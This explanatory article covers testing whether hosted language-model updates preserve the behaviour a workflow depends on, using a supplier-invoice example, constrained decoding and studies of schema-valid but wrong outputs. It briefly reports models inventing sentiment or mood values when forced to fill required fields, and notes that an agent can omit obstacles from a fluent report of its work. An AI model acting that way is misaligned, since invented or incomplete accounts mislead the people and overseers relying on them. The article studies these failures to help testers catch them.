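# Testing whether AI model updates preserve the behaviour that workflows depend on

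## How a model update reaches a working system

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text, piece by piece. It does this using numerical parameters, called weights, that a company set by training the model on a very large body of writing. Most businesses rent access to a model from a provider such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude, rather than running one themselves. Their software sends requests to the model over the internet. A workflow consists of the programs and people that use the model's output to get a task done.

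Providers often change their models. A model update, in the broad sense, is any change that can alter a model's responses, including new weights, new serving software, a different default setting or a revised prompt on the provider's side. Any of these can happen without a change to the customer's own code. Testing an update means checking whether it preserves the behaviour a workflow needs. The practice takes its name and much of its method from regression testing, which programmers have long used, but it lacks several things that make regression testing work for ordinary software.

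### A supplier email and its record

Suppose a company buys from a few hundred suppliers, who ask for payment by ordinary email. A model turns each email into a record with five fields, and a payments program acts on the record. If the last field holds "pay", the program sends the money on the due date to the bank account it has on file. If it holds "hold", the record goes to a clerk and no money moves. Here is one email:

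> From: Jana Brandt, Brandt Verpackung GmbH
> Date: 12 November 2026
> Subject: Invoice 20418
>
> Hello,
>
> the cartons for November came to 4.850,00 EUR. We have credited you 350,00 EUR for the damaged pallet, which leaves 4.500,00 EUR. Terms are 30 days from today, as usual.
>
> We are changing banks this month, so please wait for our new account details before you send anything.
>
> Best regards,
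> Jana Brandt

And this is the correct record:

```
{
  "supplier": "Brandt Verpackung GmbH",
  "amount": 4500.00,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "due_date": "2026-12-12",
  "action": "hold"
}
```

The model has to do more than copy text to produce this answer. Brandt writes numbers the German way, with a full stop between thousands and a comma before the cents. The first sum in the email is the wrong one to use because of the credit. The due date isn't stated anywhere, so the model has to work it out. The answer is "hold" because the company has its own rule to hold whenever the sender asks for a delay, disputes a sum or announces new bank details, which is a common pretext for fraud.

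### What the program sends and what comes back

Each request contains the name of a model, settings and a prompt. In its guide to text generation, OpenAI compares the parts of a prompt to a function and its arguments. Here, the function is the developer's instructions, which list the five fields and the rule for "hold" and stay the same on every call, and the argument is the email. The effort setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The developer can also require the answer as JSON, the format of the record above, with a fixed set of fields. The company's code then extracts the record from the response and passes it on.

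The response is partly a matter of chance. A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token that could come next, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This is sampling. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how much the draw favours the front-runner:

*p(i)* = exp(*z(i)*/*T*) / Σ exp(*z(j)*/*T*)

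In a made-up example with only two possible tokens, "hold" has a score of 3 and "pay" has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model produces "hold" 88% of the time and "pay" 12% of the time. At 0.5, the share of "pay" falls to about 2%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the model should always produce "hold". However, Anthropic has warned in its API reference that results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0, so in practice the model may still sometimes produce "pay".

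On some of the newest models, customers can no longer set the temperature. GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), accepts no custom temperature and does not return the probabilities of its tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells customers to leave temperature out. A team running Astra therefore can't turn the randomness down or look up the probability of "pay". It has to estimate that probability by sending the same email many times and counting how often "pay" comes back.

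### The layers behind a model's name

When people talk about a new model, they usually mean new weights. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI pointed `chat-latest`, one of the model names it offers to developers, at the newest model in ChatGPT. A program that sent the same request to `chat-latest` on the 23rd and the 25th reached two models with different weights.

The serving layer is the software and chips that route requests, turn inputs into numbers, run the model's weights and select the output tokens. Changes to this layer can affect a workflow even when the model's name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug in how both models encoded images, kept the names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. For a company that receives scanned invoices from suppliers, this fix was a model update. In March,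 OpenAI had fixed a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4 and told customers they did not need to do anything. Some serving changes may affect only speed. When OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026, it said the weights had not changed. This rules out one cause of different answers but does not establish that the answers stayed the same.

Even the interface a program uses to reach a model can affect the model's behaviour. *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior* describes differences, some substantial, in how the same models behave on OpenAI's newer and older interfaces. It also mentions an unverified suspicion that the effect occurs only in fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose.

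Default settings are easier to overlook. If a request does not specify reasoning effort, the provider's default applies, and defaults differ between models. GPT-5 defaulted to medium effort, while GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, defaulted to none. Anthropic's default rose from medium on Claude Opus 5.5 to high on Claude Fable 5.2. A request that omits effort still succeeds after the switch, and the change shows only in cost, speed and results. By contrast, a request that tries to turn reasoning off on Fable 5.2 returns an error, which a developer will probably fix the same day.

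Providers can also add text to what the model receives, either in a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's input) or in later insertions. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI's Agents API, a service for running models on longer tasks, has offered periodic reminders of the current time, which are off by default. If OpenAI turned them on for everyone, a model processing Brandt's email on 20 November might use the date in the reminder as "today" and count thirty days from the wrong date.

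The last layer is the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompt, tools and memory. Some customers write their own, but the Agents API comes with one. On that same day in October, OpenAI changed how this harness handles compaction, which shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits. Compaction now runs in the background unless the customer opts out. If Brandt had asked for the delay ten messages earlier in a long thread, whether the model received her request would have depended on when compaction ran and what it kept.

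### Snapshots, aliases and silent updates

The customer's main defence against most of this is the model name in the request. A snapshot is a name tied to one dated version, such as `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. `chat-latest` is an alias, and OpenAI announced six versions of it between May and November 2026. OpenAI also changed what the alias stood for, from the newest of ChatGPT's "Instant" models in the spring to the newest model open to paying subscribers by August. It recommends other names for production use. Google replaces the model behind its "latest" names at every release, with two weeks' notice by email, and says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

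A model's name does not always show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its names with that generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* treats this confusion as common. For the older kind of name, Anthropic's *Models overview* said in 2025 that the alias usually moved to a new snapshot within a week. In September 2026, OpenAI's reference page for its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, explained that snapshots let customers lock in a version, but it listed only one name, `gpt-6-astra`, which has no date.

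A silent update is one that the provider makes without notice and without changing the model's name. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) describes an early case, in which OpenAI's `gpt-3.5-turbo` had changed twice by November 2023 and nothing in the interface showed it. The paper compares the two snapshots used under that name on labelling 1,000 internet comments as toxic or non-toxic. With a one-line instruction, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1%, but when the prompt also included two worked examples, it rose from 73.3% to 77.4%. The same update could therefore have improved results for one customer and worsened them for another. Accuracy is a poor guide on this data, since only 41 of the comments were toxic and a program that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%. Because so few comments were toxic, at least 288 of the newer snapshot's 329 errors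 with the one-line prompt must have been harmless comments that it labelled toxic. These models are long out of date, but providers still offer fixed names under which the model can change.

Using a snapshot, which programmers call pinning, fixes the model's weights but not the software around them. Anthropic promises never to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but reserves the right to change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. It says such a change is the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave differently, and describes the effects as occasional and minor. That is presumably true most weeks, but the serving bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August 2025 had more than minor effects.

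### Regression testing, and why it does not carry over

Ordinary software also depends on other people's code. Suppose the payments program uses a date library to add thirty days to a date, and an earlier version of the library gave wrong dates in leap years. The developers wrote a test to check that 30 January 2028 plus thirty days gives 29 February. When a new version comes out, they install it on a spare machine and run this test along with several hundred others. If the leap-year test fails, the new version has a regression, meaning that it has lost a behaviour that somebody still wants. The developers report the bug and stay on the version they were using. As Ma and colleagues put it, one failing test in traditional software indicates a bug.

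This routine works because the library's manual defines what adding thirty days means, the same date always gives the same result, and the library changes only when the developers install an update. All three conditions hold less reliably for a hosted model.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that providers give customers no behavioural specification to test against, and that release notes describe general improvements without covering a given application's formats or business rules. Providers do specify the interface. In its *API Overview*, OpenAI commits to avoiding breaking changes to the API where it reasonably can, but warns that model behaviour between snapshots is "subject to change". *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026) calls the prompt itself a behavioural specification. The prompt does record what the customer wants, but no provider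 has promised that the next model will follow a customer's rule about new bank details as the present one does.

The same email also does not always give the same record, because of the sampling described above. Badagi and colleagues regard repeatability as the foundation of conventional testing, which may overstate the contrast, since programmers have dealt with unreliable network services for years. Chishti and colleagues concede this, but reply that such services usually come with version numbers and service agreements, while a hosted model offers little of either and answers in free-form language. In their own trial, a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed all their tests one day and failed one of them the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change in Anthropic's infrastructure. With three to five runs per prompt, through a web page that displayed no exact version,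 the failure could equally have been due to chance variation in the model's output.

Customers have some control over when a hosted model changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning model versions to control when updates occur, and OpenAI gives developers the same advice. However, providers such as OpenAI regularly retire old models, including pinned ones. Of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested, all released within eighteen months, four were already scheduled to shut down the following year. A company can therefore only postpone the move to a new hosted model, whereas it can keep an old version of its date library indefinitely.

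The company therefore has to work out what must stay the same, for whom, and how anyone would know, because its provider cannot do this for it. The payments program needs an amount it can parse and one of two exact words. The model's prose style doesn't affect the program, but it might matter a lot to a colleague who reads the model's summaries. The clerk needs to keep receiving the doubtful cases, and few enough of the others to have time for them. Brandt needs her 4,500 euros in the right account. If an update turned her "hold" into "pay", the record would still have five valid fields and the program would act on it without reporting an error. Brandt would probably be the first to notice, some time after 12 December, when she wrote to ask where the money was.

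## Why well-formed output can still be wrong

The payments program can reject a record with a missing field or a misspelt "hold", but it cannot detect that Brandt asked the company to wait. Much of the software built on language models has the same weakness. It checks the form of an answer, because that is easy, and then acts on the answer without checking whether the content is correct.

### Five properties of an output

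An output can read well, parse, be schema-valid, contain the right values and lead to the right action. Here, output parses if it is legal JSON, which a program can split into named fields. It is schema-valid if it also has the fields and types listed in the schema, the developer's written description of the format. Each of the first four rows below gives an output for Brandt's email that has one of these properties but lacks the next.

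| Property | Output | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reads well | We owe Brandt Verpackung 4,500 euros on 12 December, but please hold the payment until its new bank details arrive. | The program cannot split a sentence into fields. |
| Parses | `{"supplier": "Brandt Verpackung GmbH", "amount": "4.500,00 EUR", "due_date": "2026-12-12", "action": "hold"}` | The amount is text instead of a number, and the currency field is missing. |
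| Schema-valid | `{"supplier": "Brandt Verpackung GmbH", "amount": 4.5, "currency": "EUR", "due_date": "2026-12-12", "action": "hold"}` | The model took the German full stop for a decimal point. |
| Right values | `{"supplier": "Brandt Verpackung GmbH", "amount": 4500.00, "currency": "EUR", "due_date": "2026-12-12", "action": "pay"}` | The facts match the email, but the company's rule calls for "hold". |
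| Right action | The same record with "hold" | Nothing |

"Values" here means the first four fields, which report what the email says. The last field is a decision.

The five properties don't strictly build on one another. The sentence in the first row has every fact right, and the clerk could act on it at once even though the program can't. The record with 4.5 euros does no immediate harm, because its "hold" gives the clerk a chance to spot the mistake. A perfect record doesn't guarantee the right action either. If a supplier sends the same invoice twice, two correct records can lead to two payments.

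### How constrained decoding works

Training makes a model follow a required format most of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o with extra training on complicated schemas matched them 93% of the time on the company's own benchmark. Constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format, raised this to 100%.

The provider's software begins by converting the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings are legal. The model then computes its scores for the next token as usual. Before the draw, the software uses the grammar and the text so far to work out which tokens could legally follow. An opening brace is legal at the start of a record, for instance, but not halfway through a field name. The software sets the probability of every illegal token to zero, rescales the rest so that they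 add up to one, and draws from those. It repeats this for every token until the record is complete. Engineers call the filter a mask. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a formula for the rescaling, which in simplified notation is:

*p′(i)* = *p(i)* / *Z* if token *i* is legal, and 0 otherwise

Here *p(i)* is the token's original probability and *Z* is the total original probability of all the legal tokens.

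The earlier made-up example gave "hold" a score of 3 and "pay" a score of 1. Suppose the model could also write "wait", with a score of 2. At a temperature of 1, it would produce "hold" 67% of the time, "wait" 24% and "pay" 9%. The schema allows only "hold" and "pay", so the mask removes "wait", *Z* is 0.76, and the other two rise to 88% and 12%. The mask therefore makes both the correct answer and the wrong payment more likely. Without the mask, "wait" would have stopped the program and somebody would have looked at the email. With the mask, about one in eight of those cases ends in "pay".

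The guarantee is therefore narrow. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes it as a guarantee about the decoding procedure, which doesn't cover whether the output finishes or whether its content is correct. Even the format can fail when the model refuses a request on safety grounds or a response hits its length limit, according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*.

A mask can also block something the model needs to do. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that when a model calls tools by writing a special tag, an active JSON grammar blocks that tag. If the model needed to look Brandt up in a supplier database before answering, it might have to fill in the record without the lookup, and the record would still be schema-valid.

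### How often valid records are wrong

When a model extracts an amount from an email into a record, training and constrained decoding make the right format nearly certain, whatever the email says. A program can check that format without knowing the answer, because the schema is the same for every email, but checking the amount requires reading the email correctly. An update can therefore make the model worse at reading emails while every record still passes the format check.

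This shows only that well-formed records can be wrong. Several studies from 2026 have tried to measure how often they are. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 5,000 short texts based on Wikipedia, each with a question and a schema to fill in. The prompt included the schema, but the main test did not enforce it. A value counted as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

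Sixteen of the models complied with the schema more than 97% of the time, but 17–25% of their values were wrong. (The paper gives the range as 17–31%, but the 31% belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, which complied only 86% of the time.) GPT-5.4 complied 99.9% of the time, yet fewer than half of its records were right in every field. Errors add up across a record, so if each of five fields is right 96% of the time, independently of the others, only 82% of records are entirely right.

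These figures probably overstate the real error rate. A model that writes "United States" where the reference has "American" gets no credit. In the paper's own example, one of the six values is a free-text explanation scored the same way, so a model could get every fact right and still score only 83%. The best overall score in the study is also 83%, although other schemas may have no free-text field. But some of the errors are clearly real. In a smaller test on meeting transcripts, one model gave a product's target age as "25 to 35" when the speakers had said 15 to 35.

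The same results allow a rough comparison between two generations of one provider's models. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, schema compliance rose from 97.4% to 98.8%, while the share of right values fell from 81.1% to 79.5%. On a softer score that gives partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5 did slightly better, 87.8% against 87.2%, so it may just have worded more of its answers differently from the expected ones. Different wording would be harmless in a summary for a colleague, but it would break a program that looks up suppliers by their exact names. Singh and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning effort, so a customer using the default might see a different result.

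Restaurant orders are closer to the payments case, because a program acts on them. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) wrote 300 orders for a seven-item menu and tested four open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on them, both with the schema only in the prompt and with it enforced. An order passed only if the model correctly chose to accept it, reject it or ask a question, and got every item, size, change and dietary restriction right. Li separately counted the orders that a model accepted even though they conflicted with an allergy or diet, or asked for something the restaurant didn't offer. Each cell in the table gives the percentage with the schema only in the prompt, then with it enforced.

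| Model | Schema-valid | Fully right | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 → 100 | 83.0 → 81.3 | 0.3 → 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7 → 100 | 31.7 → 36.0 | 13.3 → 8.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 → 100 | 31.3 → 30.7 | 15.0 → 14.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.7 → 100 | 0.0 → 2.0 | 45.0 → 41.7 |

Enforcing the schema raised Llama's share of valid orders by 31 percentage points, but its share of correct orders rose by only about four, a gain small enough to be chance. Gemma's valid orders included satay noodles for a customer who had just mentioned a peanut allergy. Nearly a fifth of GPT-OSS's orders were wrong with the schema enforced, but it accepted none that it should have refused. The strict score also penalises slips such as leaving out a default size, which a kitchen would probably get right anyway. The menu and the orders are artificial, so the percentages don't carry over to other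 businesses.

Comparing different models shows that well-formed output can be wrong, but it doesn't show a single change making output less accurate while it stays well-formed. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) comes closer to showing this. Ray had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt asked for JSON, every entry was schema-valid and 91.5% were correct. When Ray switched on constrained decoding for the same schema, without changing the model's weights, every entry was still valid but only 48.0% were correct. Of the 104 wrong entries, 102 were wrong only in the duration. In one, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one. A company that counted only invalid entries would have missed the drop in accuracy.

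Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding itself causes such losses. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a mask can't make the correct answer less likely if the schema allows that answer and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. The rise of "hold" from 67% to 88% is an example. In their experiments on open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding did at least as well as free generation, and they attribute most of the losses in earlier work to differences in prompts and formats.

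Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reports the opposite. On 200 maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 25.3 percentage points when Verma enforced JSON instead of just requesting it, while Qwen3-8B's fell by only 1.2. Some of the disagreement may arise because the proof holds the model's reasoning fixed, whereas a strict format can cut that reasoning short. It is still unclear why enforcement affected the meeting durations in Ray's test. The effect is probably small for large hosted models. When Singh and colleagues tried enforcement on three of them, including GPT-5.4, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points.

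This dispute matters less than it seems to a company that wants to know whether its records are right, because enforcement may not improve correctness even where it does no harm. Verma also tested tool calls, in which a model fills in the arguments of a function for a program to run. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote valid calls every time without enforcement, and adding it left their share of correct calls unchanged at around 55%.

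The one study here that used invoices had similar results, although with an old model. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o mini on synthetic invoices and complaints through six software set-ups. Automatic scoring flagged 642 of 1,194 schema-valid records as not fully correct. A single wrong field was enough to trigger a flag, and no human had confirmed the flags. In the three best set-ups, the model got roughly nine in ten fields right.

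### Fields that demand an answer

Some wrong values come from the schema. OpenAI's version of constrained decoding requires the model to fill in every field, although a developer can allow "null", meaning no value. The company's guide warns that a model may invent content when the input is unrelated to the schema. If a supplier forgets to mention payment terms and `due_date` must hold a date, the model will have to put one there.

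Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested this on thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. In one test, Usman asked about the public reaction to social media posts that showed how many likes and replies they had received but not what the replies said. When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it made up a reaction in one of 40 trials. When it had to fill in a sentiment field from a fixed list of options, it made one up in all 40. When the list included "insufficient evidence", it chose that every time.

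The Claude models responded differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required fields in all 40 trials and explained why in prose, which a program would register as a format failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled them in and invented the reaction in 90% of trials. A company that moved this task from Haiku to Sonnet would see format failures fall sharply and might well count that as an improvement, even though most of the new records would contain an invented reaction.

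The type of field also affected whether a model invented information. Given support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in 20 of 20 trials, because the field accepted only a fixed set of moods. It never invented a quotation, since the quotation field accepted any text and the model could write that none was available. None of the three Claude models invented anything about the customer, so Sonnet's behaviour on the posts would have been a poor guide to its behaviour on the tickets.

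Schemas should therefore give the model a valid alternative to inventing an answer. The supplier record already does this in part with "hold". The company could also allow an empty due date and have the program treat it as a reason to hold. This might not be enough with a cheaper model. All nine open-weight models in Usman's test still invented a reaction in at least 60% of trials when they had a valid alternative. The hosted models now have successors that may do better or worse, so the company would need to repeat the test on whichever model it uses.

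### Whether readers notice

Good form can also mislead a person or model asked to catch the wrong values that format checks miss. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators graded answers from language models over three rounds. They tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, which help errors go unnoticed. The study describes how evaluators behaved, but measuring the size of the effect would require an experiment that varied length or polish alone.

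A reader's confidence is a weak guide to whether output is correct. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and models judged online comments, some of which contained logical fallacies. A fallacy affected people's ratings of a comment's logic much more than it affected their confidence in those ratings. The models were more confident than the people. The experiment mainly tested the effect of labels saying whether a human or an AI had written the comment, so it offers only indirect evidence about fluency.

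Whether readers notice an error depends largely on whether they can check what they are reading. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the same answers to 30 medical questions, but only the physicians rated accuracy and potential harm. The lay people rated how easy the answers were to understand and how far they trusted them. A clerk who sees only the finished record can't judge its accuracy either, however experienced, because 4,850 euros looks as plausible as 4,500. With the email alongside, the clerk can find the credit in a few seconds. Longer reports are harder to check because an agent (a model that carries out a task in several steps) can leave an obstacle out of an otherwise fluent account of its work.

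There is little recent direct evidence on how fluency and length affect the grades given by model judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs. A company could test its own judge by pairing correct but plainly worded summaries of supplier emails with polished summaries that contain a wrong amount, and counting how often the judge prefers the wrong one. If the judge makes mistakes at a known rate, the company can correct its results for them.

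### When form is informative

Form still matters. A program can't use a record it can't parse, however accurate the content. In Ray's main experiment, on small models doing short puzzles, 19.7% of answers were right when the prompt merely asked for JSON, but only 12.0% were both right and in a usable format. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) notes that preventing malformed tool calls makes small models much more accurate for very little engineering work.

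Format failures are also easier to deal with, because software can detect them and ask the model to try again, whereas a wrong amount in the correct format doesn't trigger a repair. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) tested this approach on clinical records with three models, whose output followed the required standard between 86% and 92% of the time. Nearly all the failures were format errors, and automatic checking and repair generally fixed them within two rounds.

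Form is also some evidence of quality when the models being compared are very unequal. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, the two models that complied least with their schemas also had the fewest correct values, although this is partly because the scoring gave no credit for values in an invalid record. The relationship disappears among better models. Of the sixteen that complied more than 97% of the time, GLM-4.7 had the most correct values but complied the least. The same is probably true of fluency. A model that can't write coherent sentences is unlikely to get arithmetic right, but fluency is little help in choosing between two recent models that both write well.

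How much a valid record reveals depends on how often wrong answers are valid too. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of being right, given a valid record = odds of being right × *P*(valid | right) / *P*(valid | wrong)

When a model can fail at the format, wrong answers may come out malformed more often than right ones. If they do, a valid record is mild evidence of a right answer. Constrained decoding removes that evidence by making nearly every record valid, whether the answer is right or wrong. Even without constrained decoding, validity may not be evidence of a right answer. When the prompt in Ray's puzzles only asked for JSON, about one in five answers was right, and the share was no higher among the valid ones.

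The supplier company should investigate a sudden rise in format failures on the day it appears, even if the model turns out not to be at fault. One of the set-ups that Shapiro and colleagues tested produced valid records in exactly a third of cases on three of its five tasks. Each case ran three times, so this looks more like a fault that spoiled two of the three runs than a model that had trouble with the schema. A week without format failures after an update offers little reassurance, because the company would expect that result with the schema enforced, whether or not the new model can still read Brandt's commas.

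## Which behaviours a workflow depends on

An update changes many small details of a model's output, and most make no difference to the company that pays suppliers. If the new model writes the currency before the amount, the payments program is unaffected because it reads both fields by name. But if the model shortens "Brandt Verpackung GmbH" to "Brandt Verpackung", the program may fail to find the supplier and stop. The company has to tell harmless changes from harmful ones before it can decide what to test.

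A workflow depends on a behaviour if, for some input it really receives, changing only that behaviour in the model's output would change the result in a way that somebody cares about. The input has to stay the same because suppliers change too, and an unchanged model will give more "hold" answers in a month with more disputed invoices. Somebody has to care about the difference because any change in the output alters something, even if only a line in a log file.

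### Capabilities, behaviours and requirements

A workflow depends on a model's behaviour, which is what the model does with the requests the workflow actually sends, rather than on its capabilities, which are what it can do when suitably asked. For example, a model may be able to read German numbers but still return 4.5 for "4.500,00" when the company's prompt doesn't mention them. The payments program would then receive 4.5 instead of 4,500.

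Written requirements can also differ from what the workflow depends on. The company's prompt may still forbid greetings, although nothing depends on that instruction now that the enforced schema makes them impossible. Conversely, the program needs each supplier's name exactly as it appears in its own files, but perhaps nobody wrote that down because the first model happened to copy names in full.

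Workflows commonly depend on unwritten behaviour of this kind, and updates tend to disrupt it. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated only ten of the requirements for its task. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This was more common for requirements about format (70.7%) than for those that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather (22.9%).

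Yang and colleagues then compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. The rate of meeting a requirement fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for skimmable text, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce it between May and August 2024. These models are old and the percentages have surely changed, but the likely reason for the gap still applies. The new model receives any instruction in the prompt, whereas behaviour that the prompt doesn't specify came from the old model's training and may be lost after the next round of training.

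### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

A public example from the summer of 2023 showed that a model's behaviour can change separately from its capability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4. They asked both to solve 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that runs programs against tests, and to reply with only code. They submitted the answers unedited, and the share that passed fell from 52% to 10%. They also asked whether numbers were prime, with an instruction to think step by step, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Many people took an early version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

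Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed this in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They pointed out that the June model had started to wrap its code in the marks that chat windows use to display code. LeetCode can't run code with those marks around it, and the early version of the paper hadn't checked whether the code between them was correct. That version had also tested only prime numbers, so a model would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "composite", without doing any arithmetic. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that the update had changed the guess and that neither version could do the task.

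The revised paper supports them on the code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June model solved 35 of the 50 problems, while the March model solved 26. Formatting therefore accounts for the entire fall, and June GPT-4 may well have been better at programming.

The critics' case is weaker on prime numbers. The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a balanced list of 500 primes and 500 composites. The March model got most of both kinds right, while the June model called 98.7% of the numbers composite. (The paper gives 99.7%, but the two shares it adds total 98.7%.) The two teams probably disagree about the March model because they chose their composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every composite with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Only about 5% of composites between 1,000 and 20,000, the range both teams used, pass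 that filter. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in that range, so nearly all of the ones they used had a small factor that the March model could have detected.

The June model had also stopped showing its work, and its answers averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 in March. The instruction to think step by step had raised the March model's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but it made no difference in June. Whether different wording would have made the June model write out its steps is a question about capability. In slides from that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still maintained that there was no evidence of lost capability and that eliciting it now took slightly different prompts.

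Both sides can be right, because they were answering different questions. Suppose a company's program automatically ran the code GPT-4 wrote. If the LeetCode figures carried over, its success rate would have dropped from about half to a tenth, and a few lines of code to strip the marks would then have raised it to 70%. A programmer who copied code from a chat window by hand would have been unaffected. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that users get little comfort from hearing that a capability still exists when their prompts no longer elicit it, and that deployed code might break. Vishal Misra, a Columbia professor who had used GPT to build data interfaces, described the experience in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*: "your whole application that you built on top starts misbehaving".

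The same update also repaired a workflow. Chen and colleagues tested a question-answering program, built with the popular toolkit LangChain, that accepted replies only in a set format. Its final answers were right 1.2% of the time with the March model and 37.8% with the June model. In one case the March model correctly found that two politicians were both Democrats, but the program could not parse the reply. A smaller change in the update could break a workflow. When the prompt asked for "yes" or "no" in square brackets, the June model began its answer with a capital letter, and the share of replies that followed the instruction exactly fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. A program that looks for "[yes]" would reject nearly every reply, even though a person would read the same answer.

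### Hyrum's law

Programmers have long known that people can come to depend on details as small as a lower-case letter without intending to. Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the documentation promises. Users of ordinary software might depend on the wording of an error message, while users of a language model can depend on the length of an answer, a turn of phrase or a regular mistake.

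The law follows mostly from the number of customers. Suppose one customer in 10,000 has a program that breaks when "yes" gains a capital letter. If a provider with *n* customers makes that change, the chance that it breaks nobody's program is (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, which is 99% for 100 customers and about 0.005% for 100,000. A large provider is therefore practically certain to break something for someone, and cannot promise otherwise without freezing the model. A single company is much less likely to be affected by a change to any one quirk, and it may be able to make a useful list of the behaviours it depends on, which the provider can't do for every customer.

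Providers learn about some dependences after an update breaks them. Feathers observes in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* that people complain, usually quickly, when compatibility breaks, and that users can force a supplier this way to keep behaviour it would rather drop. Some dependences, such as attachment to a model's persona, would never appear in a technical specification. On a help page for people who must adapt to a new model's persona after an old model retires, Anthropic suggests trying both models side by side on the conversations that matter most to them.

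The law can apply inside a company too. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) lists "undeclared consumers" as a risk, meaning programs or people that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. For example, someone in finance may have built a spreadsheet that forecasts cash from the supplier records. If the developers who run the model have never seen the spreadsheet, it won't be on their list.

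### Code that relies on a mistake

Suppose the company's old model always counts the invoice date as the first of the thirty days, and so gives Brandt's due date as 11 December. A developer notices the pattern and has the payments program add a day to every date. The new model counts correctly and returns 12 December, but the program still adds a day and pays on the 13th.

By the definition, the workflow depended on the old model's mistake, even though nobody wanted it, because correcting the mistake makes payments late for the same emails. The model has not regressed, because it has lost nothing that anyone still wanted. A test that compares each record with the correct one would count the new model as an improvement. Only a test that follows the record through to the payment date would show the harm. The fix is to remove the extra day when the new model is introduced.

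Some corrections for a model's mistakes are safe to leave in place after an update. Code that strips the display marks from GPT-4's programs, for example, does nothing when there are no marks. Corrections that apply whether or not the mistake has occurred can cause problems, and prompt instructions are often of this kind. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that prompts written to make older Claude models use their tools more often may make Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use them too often. It recommends replacing phrases such as "CRITICAL: You MUST" with an ordinary request.

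*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) examines rules that developers add to a coding agent's instructions after it makes a mistake. In a replay of four past failures on a current model, three did not recur, with or without the corrective rule. Each condition had only three runs, so these failures may still happen occasionally. A rule that is no longer needed probably does no harm in most cases beyond making the prompt longer, but developers get no indication of which rules those are.

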